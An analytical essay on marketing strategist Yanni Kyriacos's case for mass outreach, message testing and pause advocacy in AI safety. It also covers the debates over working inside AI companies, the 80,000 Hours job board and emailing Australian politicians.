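# Yanni Kyriacos's case for public campaigning and marketing in AI safety

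## The first calls for mass outreach, 2023

Yanni Kyriacos is a marketing strategist and community organiser who co-founded AI Safety ANZ, a group for people in Australia and New Zealand who want to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 Kyriacos has argued that the people most worried about those risks put too little effort into reaching the public and politicians. The argument draws on a career outside the field. *Yanni Kyriacos*, a profile on the website of the effective-giving charity Giving What We Can, lists 14 years in start-ups, media companies, social platforms, consultancies, and public relations and advertising agencies. Kyriacos spent eight years in the strategy departments of advertising agencies, where staff decide which message a client should give each audience.

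Kyriacos has made the case piecemeal, in questions, comments and quick takes (short, informal posts) on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the AI safety field argues in public. The tone varies from post to post, and the position sometimes changes too.

The EA Forum's *AI safety* page defines AI safety as the study of ways to reduce the risks that AI poses. Kyriacos and their audience care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, has supplied much of the field's money and many of its staff.

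For years the field concentrated on technical research and expert audiences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about its arguments, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed them on a popular podcast, but the field was wary of mass outreach, meaning communication aimed at the general public through advertising, news media, social media or events. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, an article from the explainer site AISafety.info, attributes this wariness to fears of giving people a bad impression of the subject and of attracting badly aimed mass attention. A clumsy campaign might make the topic look silly to the officials who would later need to take it seriously, or create demand for the wrong laws. The article acknowledges that the field was "possibly" too cautious.

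That began to change quickly in the spring of 2023, as the posts listed under the EA Forum's *Public communication on AI safety* show. On 29 March, forum members were discussing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* that demanded a complete shutdown. Within a week, another member had written two posts urging people to keep seeking press coverage. Kyriacos joined a discussion that had already begun, and asked, as a practitioner, whether any of the messages worked.

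Kyriacos has pressed for mass outreach while mostly doing an older kind of organising. AI Safety ANZ describes its mission as building a large and influential local community, and its events recruit people into the field. In one quick take, Kyriacos reported eight months of monthly meetups in five cities, each drawing about ten people, half of them new. The meetups cost $3,600 in total, or $6 for each new connection between attendees. The $6 figure depends on every newcomer making three connections, which nobody seems to have counted. In 2026 Kyriacos announced that TARA, a part-time technical course, had accepted about 75 participants across six Asia-Pacific cities.

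### Who was testing the messages?

In *Who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging?*, posted to the EA Forum on 15 April 2023, Kyriacos (2023) asked whether anyone was doing message testing, which means measuring how sample audiences respond to different messages before or during a campaign. The post is barely a hundred words long and consists mostly of a list of five things worth measuring.

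The first item on Kyriacos's list is salience, which usually refers to how readily an issue or message comes to mind without prompting. Kyriacos added that people should both remember the message and attribute it correctly to its sender. A message is persuasive if it gets people to do something, which is a stricter test than whether they agree. Likability is the improvement in people's feelings towards a topic or brand, and attention is whether they notice. Associations are the attributes that come to mind when someone meets the message. Kyriacos treated the choice of channel, such as outdoor posters, social media, audio or online video, as a separate matter.

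The list is useful because a message can do well on one measure and badly on another. In an invented example, a campaign spends $1,000 on each of two radio advertisements, and each reaches 1,000 listeners. The first is a comic sketch about a robot butler. In the second, a parent asks listeners to ring their member of parliament about AI.

| Measure (invented figures) | Comic sketch | Parent's appeal |
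|---|---|---|
| Attention: listeners who notice it | 600 | 250 |
| Likability: listeners who feel warmer towards the campaign | 300 | 90 |
| Salience: listeners who recall it next day and name the campaign | 40 | 110 |
| Persuasion: listeners who ring their member of parliament | 4 | 20 |
| Associations: what comes to mind | Films, gadgets | Children, parliament |

The sketch scores much higher than the appeal on attention and likability. But most of those who remember it think it was promoting a film, and each phone call it produces costs $250, against $50 for the appeal. If the aim is phone calls, a campaigner who tested only for attention would choose the wrong advertisement. The sketch might still be the better choice for making a hostile audience more receptive before asking it for anything. Campaigners therefore have to choose a test that fits their goal, and much of the AI safety field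 had not yet settled on a goal for the public.

Kyriacos got few answers. The only one on the EA Forum came the same day and pointed to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that studies public awareness of such risks. Kyriacos replied that this was what they wanted. On LessWrong, where Kyriacos had posted the same question, one respondent suggested talking to Robert Miles, who had been making educational videos about AI risk for more than four years. The respondent thought Miles had presumably learned a lot about general audiences, though perhaps without writing it down. The same person mentioned that Vael Gates and Collin Burns had tested in December 2022 which AI safety materials appealed to machine-learning researchers, but warned that this might not be what Kyriacos wanted. It was not really what Kyriacos wanted, but the suggestion fits the field's habit of thinking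 of researchers early on.

The Observatory came closer with a study by Alexia Georgiadis, which surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they took in material about existential risk from AI. Otto (2023) described the study in *Paper Summary* five weeks before Kyriacos asked. A commenter on *Paper Summary* warned against reading too much into samples from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey-takers, unless researchers reweight them to match the population, because the panel is well educated and liberal, and 74% of it had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This is a serious weakness for a campaign that needs the whole electorate.

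A follow-up in May, Otto's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023), applied the before-and-after method to recent media items. Concern rose most notably among people who saw an item from *The Economist*, by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the post suggested that trusted outlets may move people more. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory had also been asking people to list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and it counted anyone who named AI, robots or computers as aware. Because the question does not mention AI, it is a fair measure of the issue's salience. Neither number measures whether people will contact a politician afterwards or remember who had been speaking to them. Three years later, *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026) still described AI safety as lacking a shared body that turns audience research into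 messages others can use.

### The Campaign for AI Safety

Nik Samoylov, who ran a market research company, was already trying to do the testing and the campaigning together. Samoylov had launched the Campaign for AI Safety that spring, staffed only by Samoylov and a spouse. Samoylov had only recently come to take the danger seriously, and was struck by the laughter at a White House press conference when someone raised Yudkowsky's argument. Samoylov reasoned that few people laugh at nuclear weapons now, so public attitudes to AI could change too.

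The first responses on LessWrong were wary. One commenter said that people who have just decided AI is a very big deal tend to feel they must act at once, and that acting badly could do serious harm. The commenter advised Samoylov to find others thinking about the problem and coordinate with them, or risk the unilateralist's curse. This occurs when many people can each take a step alone, and the most optimistic person takes it even if most of the group thinks it a mistake. Another commenter liked the idea of networking and organising but saw little point in advertising without a communicative goal. A third asked how, if the campaign won government money for safety research, anyone would stop it going to people who merely relabelled their existing work. Samoylov agreed to consult more widely, but still believed that nobody would solve the technical problem soon and that only law could stop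 the race.

On 5 May 2023, Kyriacos cross-posted a newsletter from the Campaign for AI Safety to the EA Forum, fully endorsing it but making clear that Samoylov had written it. The campaign's account held $2,073.24, which Samoylov noted was less than it spent each week. More than 160 people had joined its online workspace, AGI Moratorium HQ. Samoylov had surveyed people's reactions to billboard designs and was collecting arguments for a moratorium, which would be tested the same way. The aim was to write a handbook on communicating existential risk.

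A trial advertisement was also running on two radio stations in Cairns, in northern Queensland. Samoylov had already learned from it to mention AI several times, because some listeners tune in halfway through. This is the most basic form of the attribution problem on Kyriacos's list, since a listener who misses the subject cannot remember the message correctly.

The most detailed results concerned the phrase "God-like AI", which had come into wider use that April through an essay in the *Financial Times*. The campaign's first test found that it was poorly received, especially by older people. Around the start of June, Samoylov's *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* reported a second round that scored alternatives on how agreeable people found them and how much concern they raised. No phrase of similar meaning beat "godlike AI" on both measures, and that spelling did better than "God-like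 AI". "Superintelligent AI species" was more agreeable but raised less concern, as did a longer phrase comparing the gap between AI and humans to the gap between adults and two-year-olds. "Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" raised more concern but were less agreeable. Samoylov settled on "godlike AI" as a decent working term, mainly for younger audiences.

These data illustrate Kyriacos's point about competing measures, but they are thin. The summary included no sample sizes or margins, so a reader cannot tell a clear winner from a near tie, and neither score measures whether a phrase would lead anyone to act.

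Money was the harder constraint. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) had AUD 37.33 in the bank when its financial year closed on 30 June. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute said it could spend up to $8 million on a single American campaign in 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Public response was also small. In late June, a petition to the Australian parliament had 53 signatures (Samoylov, 2023, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*). That was enough under parliament's rules, and at the end of July the petition went to the House and then to the minister for industry and science.

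The Campaign for AI Safety continued with cheaper work. It sent submissions to government inquiries, ran a competition in which students drafted a moratorium treaty, and put up billboards in San Francisco. Later in 2023 it commissioned a poll from Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company. In the poll, 57% of Australians said AI creates more problems than it solves, and one in five expected a risk of human extinction from AI within two decades. Several Australian outlets covered the poll, so it was arguably the campaign's best value in publicity. In late October the campaign was running a small set of billboards in London before the British government's AI summit, and it acknowledged that another group, Control AI, was campaigning there on a larger scale. It is unclear what happened to the Campaign for AI Safety after that.

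### Was the question over?

When Kyriacos passed on the May newsletter, they added that the question of whether to attempt mass outreach "is over", since several initiatives had already started or were about to. Kyriacos said readers now only had to decide how they wanted to be involved.

A commenter on the EA Forum found this hostile and said it was not at all obvious that the question was settled. Policy and advocacy are complicated, the commenter argued, and there was a decent chance that people would accidentally do significant harm to later efforts. The commenter also praised some of Samoylov's work, especially the testing of narratives. Someone else, not Kyriacos, replied that there might be only a few months left to secure a pause on developing more capable frontier models, and that too much analysis could be lethal.

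The LessWrong version of the Campaign for AI Safety post drew a sharper response. One commenter called the claim "a pretty bad fallacy" and gave three reasons. People who have started something can stop. Even if they could not, others would still have to decide whether to put more money into it or start something similar. And even if all of it were irreversible, it would be worth knowing whether it had been a good idea, because a bad decision may reveal a bad way of reasoning.

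The critics were right that the existence of campaigns does not show they are wise. The unilateralist's curse makes their existence even weaker evidence, because if many people are free to launch a campaign, someone will, whether or not it is a good idea. Samoylov had heard that warning at the start.

Kyriacos had a better argument available. Much of the old caution was about first impressions, and by May 2023 the public was forming those from news coverage, with or without the field's help. *How can I work on public AI safety outreach?* notes that further outreach can no longer supply people's first impression but can replace it with a better or worse informed one. This makes trying outreach less risky. It also makes quality matter more, which is a reason to test messages first, a step Kyriacos and the more cautious EA Forum commenter both supported. The argument does not settle how much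 money and effort outreach deserves compared with other work.

People in the field did not treat the matter as settled. In August 2023 a supporter of the campaign guessed that most people on the EA Forum would disagree with them about how promising it was. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes, writing for the protest group PauseAI, still called movement-building badly neglected. Kyriacos also came to put the point more modestly, writing in a later quick take in *yanni's shortform* that five times as much advocacy for a pause would be great, and that it would be fine to look again in twelve months and decide there was enough.

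## The dispute over a pause and working inside AI companies, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023, three months after saying the question of mass outreach was settled, Kyriacos was baffled that so few effective altruists were campaigning. In *Am I taking crazy pills?*, Kyriacos (2023) asked the EA Forum for the best reasons not to push for an indefinite pause on developing more capable AI. Kyriacos wanted development to stop until someone could show that the chance of an existential catastrophe was below about 0.1%, and thought it terrible that many in the movement seemed willing to let development continue.

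### Wanting a pause and campaigning for one

A forum member called Larks replied within two hours that wanting a pause and campaigning for one are different things. Someone might press a magic button that paused AI everywhere but still think advocacy was a poor use of their own time. Larks suspected that most effective altruists worried about existential risk would press the button.

Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose a global pause would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and one more year of campaigning raises the chance of a pause by one in a million. That year reduces the risk by 5 in 100 million. If a year of technical research reduces it by 10 in 100 million, research is the better choice, even for someone who badly wants a pause. But if the campaigner raises the chance of a pause by three in a million, the reduction is 15 in 100 million, and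 campaigning is better. That could happen if hardly anyone else is campaigning and the easy gains remain. Larks had more or less granted that a pause would be good, so Kyriacos gained little by arguing for that and needed to argue that an extra campaigner would achieve a lot.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another forum member, agreed about the button but doubted that anything like it existed. One problem was tractability, or how much extra effort would achieve. The other was that a partly successful campaign might be worse than none. If a government made a few careful, leading companies stop for a year, companies outside its reach could narrow the gap, leaving more competitors at the front, some of them less cautious. Chipmakers would also keep producing chips, so the paused companies could train a much larger model as soon as the pause ended. Capabilities may then jump, leaving researchers little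 time to study the steps in between. Stein-Perlman thought a slowdown would probably do net harm if it was not global, ended too early, was easy to evade or mainly held back the leading or most cautious companies.

Kyriacos replied four days later. They asked what Stein-Perlman meant by tractability, and said they worried less about extra competitors because the leading companies were so far ahead and powerful AI was only about ten years away, which presumably left the others too little time to catch up. Stein-Perlman had a similar timeline, giving even odds of human-level AI within nine years, but thought that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over companies such as Meta and Inflection.

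The timelines matter less here than Kyriacos suggested. A pause delays only the companies it covers, so they stay ahead only if their lead is longer than the pause. No lead is long enough if a few companies stop indefinitely and the rest do not.

Kyriacos had a better reply to the worry about partial success. Kyriacos argued that a moderate early win would show that campaigners had found an effective strategy they could scale up, and that Stein-Perlman seemed to be demanding a perfect strategy or nothing. Stein-Perlman partly agreed, saying that some early wins could lead towards global monitoring of computing power and oversight of large training runs, with tests for dangerous capabilities and perhaps a cap on computing power. But Stein-Perlman feared that most wins "pause-flavored" enough to please campaigners would not. This distinction seems right to me, because a law that makes companies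 report large training runs can grow into a licensing system, while a six-month voluntary halt by three companies has little lasting effect.

Stein-Perlman also asked twice for a more specific proposal, including who would pause and under what rules. Kyriacos did not give one in the thread.

In a later quick take, Kyriacos called for a global moratorium on superintelligent agents until the world had voted in a referendum to create them. A moratorium that binds everyone would avoid the harms of a partial slowdown, but it is about the hardest kind of pause to achieve.

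### How neglected was a pause?

A commenter called Pato asked how Kyriacos knew that effective altruists were content for development to continue. Kyriacos pointed to the lack of discussion of a pause on the forum, podcasts and Twitter, the "dismal success rate" of grant requests for such work, and "vibe".

This is poor evidence of what people believed, because someone can want a pause without posting about it or funding a campaign for it. It is better evidence of neglect, but still weak, because Kyriacos gave no count of posts or podcast episodes. Another member, Ben West, linked to a series of posts on slowing AI that covered an indefinite pause. EA Forum readers could easily have missed the series, and a later commenter suggested cross-posting it there.

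The grant requests could have been the strongest evidence, but Kyriacos did not say how many people had applied, which funders they had applied to, or how often those funders rejected other work. Funders might also have turned down weak applicants without objecting to the cause. The Campaign for AI Safety had almost no money in the bank, which is consistent with what Kyriacos described, but it is only one case.

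A stronger clue came later, when Kyriacos mentioned that his 52-week grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, did not cover emailing politicians. Someone who worked on the fund, speaking personally, replied that it probably could not pay for lobbying or anything close to it, but offered to help find another arrangement. At least one of the field's funders was therefore largely unable to fund this kind of advocacy, whatever its staff thought of a pause.

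### The case for working on the inside

The main alternative to public pressure was the insider strategy, which means reducing AI risk by working within AI companies, government or expert institutions. Kyriacos was critical of doing this within AI companies. In another quick take, Kyriacos wrote that anyone working on capabilities at a big AI company was either extremely confused or callous, and asked whether their own view missed some nuance.

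One commenter agreed about most such people but defended the exceptions. The commenter argued that full-time employees can influence a company's culture more easily than board members with other jobs, because they work beside their colleagues every day. They also gain expertise they can use later and see what is happening inside. Several OpenAI employees had already exposed bad behaviour, which the commenter considered extremely valuable. If the most safety-minded employees also feel the most pressure to leave, the people who remain will be less careful on average. Even so, the commenter thought few people could do this well, and warned against using it as an excuse to keep a lucrative and exciting job.

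The insider strategy also depends on goodwill. The best-known statement of this point is Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), which predates Kyriacos's posts by a year. Many readers had asked why the safety movement did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. Alexander imagined a world in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one friendly community, and said AI safety worked this way.

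Alexander answered that shame works best on those who can feel it, so a shaming campaign would hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic most, because they took safety arguments seriously, and would give the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. The dates were made up, and Alexander conceded that a choice between 2030 and 2060 might look different, because the extra years could transform safety research.

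Open hostility could also jeopardize the companies' existing cooperation. They funded safety teams, gave them access to the latest models and listened to proposals for shared safety policies. AI researchers elsewhere, who were neutral or mildly positive about safety, might come to see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. But Alexander did not reject politics, and the same essay considers a coalition for regulation that would include trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives wary of technology. The objection therefore applies strongly to shaming the companies and much less to asking voters to support a law that covers all of them.

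AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* restated Alexander's worry as one about losing an arms race, in which criticism discourages the friendliest companies and the reckless ones win. But people who fear losing the companies' goodwill may keep quiet or silence others. In *What just happened?*, a retrospective on how alignment research came to serve the companies' capabilities work, the writer recalls strongly downvoting a post, probably for fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI, and later being horrified at having been so sycophantic.

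### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism, runs a job board that included jobs at OpenAI. In July 2024, Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the company no longer deserved this help. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Raemon, it delivered nowhere near that much and disbanded the team when one of the team's leaders left. It had also widely used agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it.

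This weakened the case for working inside AI companies. OpenAI's safety team had lost its resources without any shaming campaign, so goodwill had not protected the team. Employees who have signed away the right to criticise a company also make poor whistleblowers, although some did speak out.

Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that a listing endorsed a role and not the organisation. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Barnes thought the security jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company, because the world is better off if the company's models do not leak.

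Kyriacos objected that readers do not separate a job from an employer so neatly, citing the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to another. If a trusted adviser lists a company's jobs or interviews its staff on a podcast, people will want to work there, however many caveats the adviser publishes. Kyriacos thought 80,000 Hours was relying on its audience to reason carefully, when status and emotion also influence people's choices. Many of its readers were very young and might struggle to resist pressure to share safety findings with the teams building more capable models.

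Under Raemon's post, a commenter called Elizabeth asked who could do good safety work at OpenAI but would hear of the jobs only through 80,000 Hours. If such people hardly exist, the listing mostly makes the company look good. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also thought readers would take a listing as an endorsement, said that a survey could change their mind if it found that fewer than 10% of the job board's users did so. Such a survey would have been message testing of the kind Kyriacos had asked for in 2023, and would have settled much of the argument, but nobody in the discussion produced one.

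Geoffrey Miller went further than Kyriacos and called for the campaign that Alexander had feared. He wanted effective altruists to stigmatise the whole industry so that it would lose money, talent and prestige, and argued that they could not do this while sending it recruits. His point about recruits is hard to dismiss, because a public body that recommends jobs at the companies will find it awkward to call the work shameful, even though a movement can include both people who work there and people who protest.

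80,000 Hours kept the listings but changed its wording. By August, it said in its note on OpenAI that it "posted" specific opportunities instead of recommending them, and it mentioned concerns about doing harm and about the company's treatment of staff. Raemon called this an improvement.

Kyriacos also forecast about a 75% chance that sending effective altruists to AI companies would become a contentious issue within a year, later defining this as at least ten forum posts with 100 comments between them. Someone who checked afterwards found perhaps one post that qualified. Kyriacos gave a 60% chance that 80,000 Hours would list no OpenAI jobs in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that it was dropping mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but no change to its policy on AI companies, which leaves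 the forecast unresolved. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a separate service, has also advertised an alignment research job at OpenAI as a route to "direct high impact".

### Does a targeted strategy miss more often?

Kyriacos followed the job-board dispute with a rule of thumb from their years in advertising agencies, "the more targeted the strategy, the more likely it will miss the target". Television advertisements for cars all look alike, Kyriacos argued, because they have to reach millions of people. They show a man driving a four-wheel drive over rocky ground, and at worst the viewer is indifferent. A personalised email can do better, but if the software fails and the greeting reads "Hi {First Name : Last Name}!", the recipient notices. Kyriacos thought that 80,000 Hours's advice to take certain jobs at dangerous companies was similarly risky, because it came with so many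 caveats that it was bound to go badly wrong for some young people.

The rule is a fairly good objection to the job board, because narrow advice often depends on several conditions holding at once. The role must really be safety work, the team must get its resources, and the recruit must withstand pressure, keep their judgement and be free to speak out. If each of these five conditions independently has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time. Barnes's security jobs depend on fewer of these conditions, so the rule is a weaker objection to them.

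It gives much weaker support to mass campaigns about AI. The car advertisement is safe because it says almost nothing that anyone disputes. An advertisement saying that AI could kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development, makes a contested claim to people who may find it absurd or partisan. The rule also treats how often a message misses as a measure of how much harm it does. In another invented example, a faulty email annoys 5% of 10,000 recipients, or 500 people, while a television advertisement that puts off 1% of five million viewers alienates 50,000. The Campaign for AI Safety had already found that older people reacted badly to "God-like AI", which is a reason to use different words for different audiences.

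A generic message might avoid the backlash, but a campaign for a pause eventually has to ask for one. Taken literally, the rule would also discourage writing to individual politicians, which Kyriacos was recommending as some of the easiest work available.

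## Marketing ideas and meetings with politicians, 2024 to early 2025

While arguing about a pause and the job board, Kyriacos also posted about how to campaign and tried some of the methods. By late April 2024 they had met an Australian minister, published the email they were sending to politicians and called for far more advocacy for a pause. By late January 2025 they had reduced the case to three sentences. Kyriacos wrote that AI safety has less "money, talent, political capital, tech and time", presumably than the companies building AI. They wrote that it has "only one distinct advantage: support from the general public", and that it needed to start using this immediately.

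### Is public support an advantage?

The reasoning is roughly that AI companies can outspend their critics on lobbyists, but politicians also need votes, and most voters want AI regulated. Someone therefore has to turn that opinion into pressure on politicians, and Kyriacos could see no grassroots group doing so. Their model was Results Australia, which works on global health and gets concerned citizens to deal directly with politicians. Kyriacos thought PauseAI concentrated on demonstrations and the media.

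PauseAI's founder replied that the protests were only the most visible part of its work. The founder had spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than on protests, had built a tool that helps volunteers write to their representatives, and thought most of the group's results came from this quiet lobbying. The protests supported it by recruiting volunteers and showing politicians that their visitor spoke for a larger group. Greenpeace has combined protest and lobbying for decades. Kyriacos leaned towards having separate organisations do each, but was unsure. By this account, PauseAI was already organising public support, but the founder gave no figures, so the work may have been tiny compared with the support available.

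It is also unclear how much support there is to organise. Kyriacos's email to politicians cited a poll in which 63% of Americans backed regulation to stop companies building superintelligent AI, but people can agree with a pollster about something they never otherwise think about. Kyriacos made a similar point himself when a commenter cited a 2021 survey in which 45% of Americans had a negative view of technology companies. He answered that some surveys measure prompted attitudes instead of salient ones, and the same objection applies to the poll in his email.

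Suppose that 630 of 1,000 adults agree with the pollster, 40 would mention AI if asked what worries them, and five would ever write to a politician about it (the last two figures are invented). A campaign that raises agreement from 630 to 700 produces no extra letters if none of the 70 converts writes. A campaign that persuades five more of those who already agree to write doubles the number of letters. This favours Kyriacos's emphasis on organising over further persuasion, but it means the advantage of public agreement is much smaller than the poll suggests.

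Another commenter pointed out that people also have a low opinion of the finance industry, which mostly doesn't seem to mind. Kyriacos replied that they expected much more turmoil from AI within three to five years, so the "advantage" depended partly on a forecast.

### The four Ps

Kyriacos ranked marketing among the top three skills for people who build movements. They used the word in its older sense, which is broader than advertising and covers what marketers call the four Ps: product, price, place and promotion. Kyriacos thought companies such as Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Coca-Cola offered the best training, followed by consulting firms. They listed what belongs under each P but did not work through a campaign, so the right-hand column of this table is only an illustration.

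| | What it covers | Illustration: a campaign for an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Features, benefits, quality, brand name, support | A public body that tests AI systems, which a particular minister can set up |
| Price | Cost to the buyer, discounts, payment terms | Half an hour and some embarrassment for a supporter; money and political capital for the minister |
| Place | Where and how people can get the product | A politician's inbox, local office or town-hall meeting |
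| Promotion | Advertising, public relations, direct marketing, personal selling | News stories, posters and visits from constituents |

Kyriacos's 2023 list of five message measures was almost entirely about promotion, but a campaign can also fail on product, price or place. If someone finds the message convincing but doesn't know whom to write to, the campaign has failed on place. PauseAI's tool helps with that. It also lowers the price, meaning the effort required of volunteers, because they no longer start from a blank page.

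PauseAI's *Email builder* recommends email partly because few people write to politicians about AI, so a message stands out. That benefit shrinks as more people write. Making letters easier to write can also make them worse. A forum member who replied to Kyriacos quoted the American government's advice that one well-supported public comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters.

Kyriacos's own email runs to more than 700 words and covers disinformation, mass unemployment, a universal basic income, human extinction and the concentration of power. Its clearest demand, for a national or regional AI safety body, comes in the last full paragraph, where a busy adviser could easily miss it. A commenter also found a factual error. The email said that forecasters in 2020 had expected an AI to pass university entrance exams by 2050, and that GPT-4 had done so in 2023. The forecasting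 question behind this claim required much more, including passing a Turing test and learning an old Atari game. An adviser who noticed a mistake like that could stop trusting the campaigner.

The four Ps of marketing fit a cause less well than a consumer product. A company can change what it sells to suit demand, but a campaign that stopped talking about extinction because voters preferred to hear about jobs might achieve a different goal from the one it started with.

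Around August or September 2024, in *All of yanni kyriacos's Comments + Replies*, Kyriacos gave five stars to an advertisement by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The advertisement mentioned discrimination and loss of social connection alongside larger dangers. Kyriacos judged that 90% of the message was about existential and catastrophic risk, and thought BlueDot was building a "big tent" by drawing in people who worried about AI ethics and might come to worry about extinction.

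A LessWrong commenter called the BlueDot advertisement surprisingly bad. The commenter argued that the harms it listed had little to do with why AI is uniquely dangerous, that the course had nothing that would help with election interference or loneliness, and that this made it false advertising. Someone on the EA Forum also found it misleading and doubted that bait-and-switch tactics were a good way to build a broad coalition. Kyriacos conceded that there were many reasons to dislike the advertisement, but guessed that BlueDot was running several versions, perhaps dozens, and said they wouldn't be surprised if this one performed best, because lists work.

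This doesn't answer the complaint, because an advertisement can attract the most clicks by promising something the course lacks. Whether BlueDot misled anyone depends on what it taught. A fairer measure of success would be how many of the people it attracted finished the course and thought they had got what they came for.

### Asking for an institute while keeping a pause in view

Kyriacos also borrowed an idea from *The Long and the Short of It*, by the advertising researchers Les Binet and Peter Field. As Kyriacos summarised it, marketing works best as two separate streams of work, one for immediate sales and one for long-term sales. The first creates urgency, for example with a discount that ends on Sunday. The second teaches people to connect a brand with the occasions when they want that kind of product, so they think of the brand unprompted.

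A made-up example shows why a company might neglect the second. A drinks company spends $1,000 on a discount, which sells 200 extra bottles that week and none afterwards. It spends another $1,000 on advertisements that link the drink with hot days, and these sell ten extra bottles a week for a year, or 520 in all. A manager who checks after one week will think the discount worked 20 times better.

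Kyriacos saw an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, as something Australians could "buy now". They considered existential risk and a global pause to be long-term work, which campaigners had to keep in people's minds. Kyriacos asked what share of effort each should get, but didn't suggest a figure.

This is sensible advice for anyone tempted to demand only a pause, since a politician can act on an institute this year. It also fits Stein-Perlman's view that some modest early wins could lead to stronger controls. The analogy has one important flaw, though, because the discount and the hot-day advertisements sell the same drink, while an institute and a pause are different products, and one may replace the other. A government that has set up an institute can tell worried voters that it has dealt with AI safety. But the institute's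 tests might also supply the evidence for a pause. A campaigner can't use Binet and Field's distinction to predict which of these will happen.

### What Kyriacos wanted people to do

Kyriacos's proposals differ greatly in scale. If pause advocacy took up 1% of the field's resources (an invented figure), the fivefold increase Kyriacos wanted would raise it to 5%. In late 2024 or early January 2025, Kyriacos said that more than 40% of AI safety resources should go into making national governments take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly) within three years. Kyriacos did not say what share this work already received, or which other work should lose money and staff. The fivefold increase is much easier to defend, because it needs only a small shift and people can check the results before going further.

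Kyriacos also wanted organisations to create jobs for a volunteer coordinator, who would give worried members of the public something useful to do, such as writing to politicians, and a partnerships manager, who would look for allies. Kyriacos and Greg Sadler, who runs the Australian policy group Good Ancestors, had met the president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors and found more common ground than they expected. Both sides worried about deepfakes, unemployment without a safety net, the lack of liability for AI developers and the speed of progress. Kyriacos thought the association might even support an institute, and expected a formal alliance of such groups within about a year.

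Kyriacos did not list extinction among the shared concerns. Voice actors whose recordings turn up online without payment could get what they need from a law on consent and fees, and then have little reason to keep campaigning. An alliance for an institute or a liability law looks realistic, but one for a pause would take more persuasion. To bring the two closer, Kyriacos suggested that a pause should also cover the use of existing AI across the economy, which went beyond the halt to development they had called for in 2023.

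The last proposal was to prepare messages for a wave of job losses. Kyriacos compared the moment to December 2019, just before a pandemic that governments explained badly. Kyriacos's usual example was travel agents, an industry of about three million people worldwide, and Kyriacos struggled to see how it could avoid losing more than 80% of its jobs within three years. A commenter called faul_sname offered a four-to-one bet that the 2027 data would show the share of American workers employed as travel agents still above a fifth of its level at the time. Others noted that travel agents had already survived booking websites. Even a much smaller loss would frighten people, and campaigners who wait for it will have to write their messages in a hurry, so the case for preparing does not depend on the 80% figure.

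### What 21 emails achieved

Kyriacos tested the cheapest part of this programme themselves by emailing politicians. They first reported seven emails and two meetings, then 19 emails and four meetings. When they looked back on the first year, the total was 21 emails and four meetings, a success rate of 19%. With so few emails, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 40%.

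The best-known meeting was with Australia's assistant minister for defence, who agreed to write to the minister in charge of AI and ask for an AI safety institute. The assistant minister also seemed to oppose fully autonomous weapons. Kyriacos concluded that advocacy "might be the lowest hanging fruit in AI Safety" and said every politician they met had committed to something small, such as sending an email about an institute.

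A forum member saw a parallel with Akash, an AI governance researcher who cold-emailed congressional staff in Washington and held about 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. These accounts are decent evidence that politicians and their staff will meet strangers to talk about AI.

These meetings are poor evidence of any effect on policy. The minister's promise to send an email could matter only if the email went out, the responsible minister read it and was persuaded, and the government then found the money. Politicians who accept such a meeting are also probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the request, and agreeing to send an email takes little effort. A better test would email a randomly chosen half of a list of politicians and later compare how many in each half had asked a question in parliament or signed a public statement. Even a simple count of such actions would help.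 PauseAI's Australian branch recorded in December 2025 that volunteers' emails and a question at a town-hall event had prompted five politicians to sign a Future of Life Institute statement. The signatures are public acts, although the claim about what prompted them is the group's own.

It is also unclear what a willing Australian politician could do. A commenter asked how a small country such as New Zealand, with no major AI companies, could influence AI development. Kyriacos partly anticipated this question in the email, which said that the problem needed an international solution, for which Australia would be one vote among many.

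Ten months after meeting the assistant minister, Kyriacos still knew of no well-funded organisation whose main activity was meeting politicians. This was already changing in Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague.

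Kyriacos attributed effective altruists' preference for research over protest and advocacy to temperament. Kyriacos wrote that they love research and so see a need for more of it, and that many find protesting "cringy and/or awkward" and ask themselves whether someone of high status would approve. One commenter agreed that many were averse to politics, especially those who work on AI, and recalled Yudkowsky's slogan that politics is the mind-killer. Kyriacos called that a cop-out.

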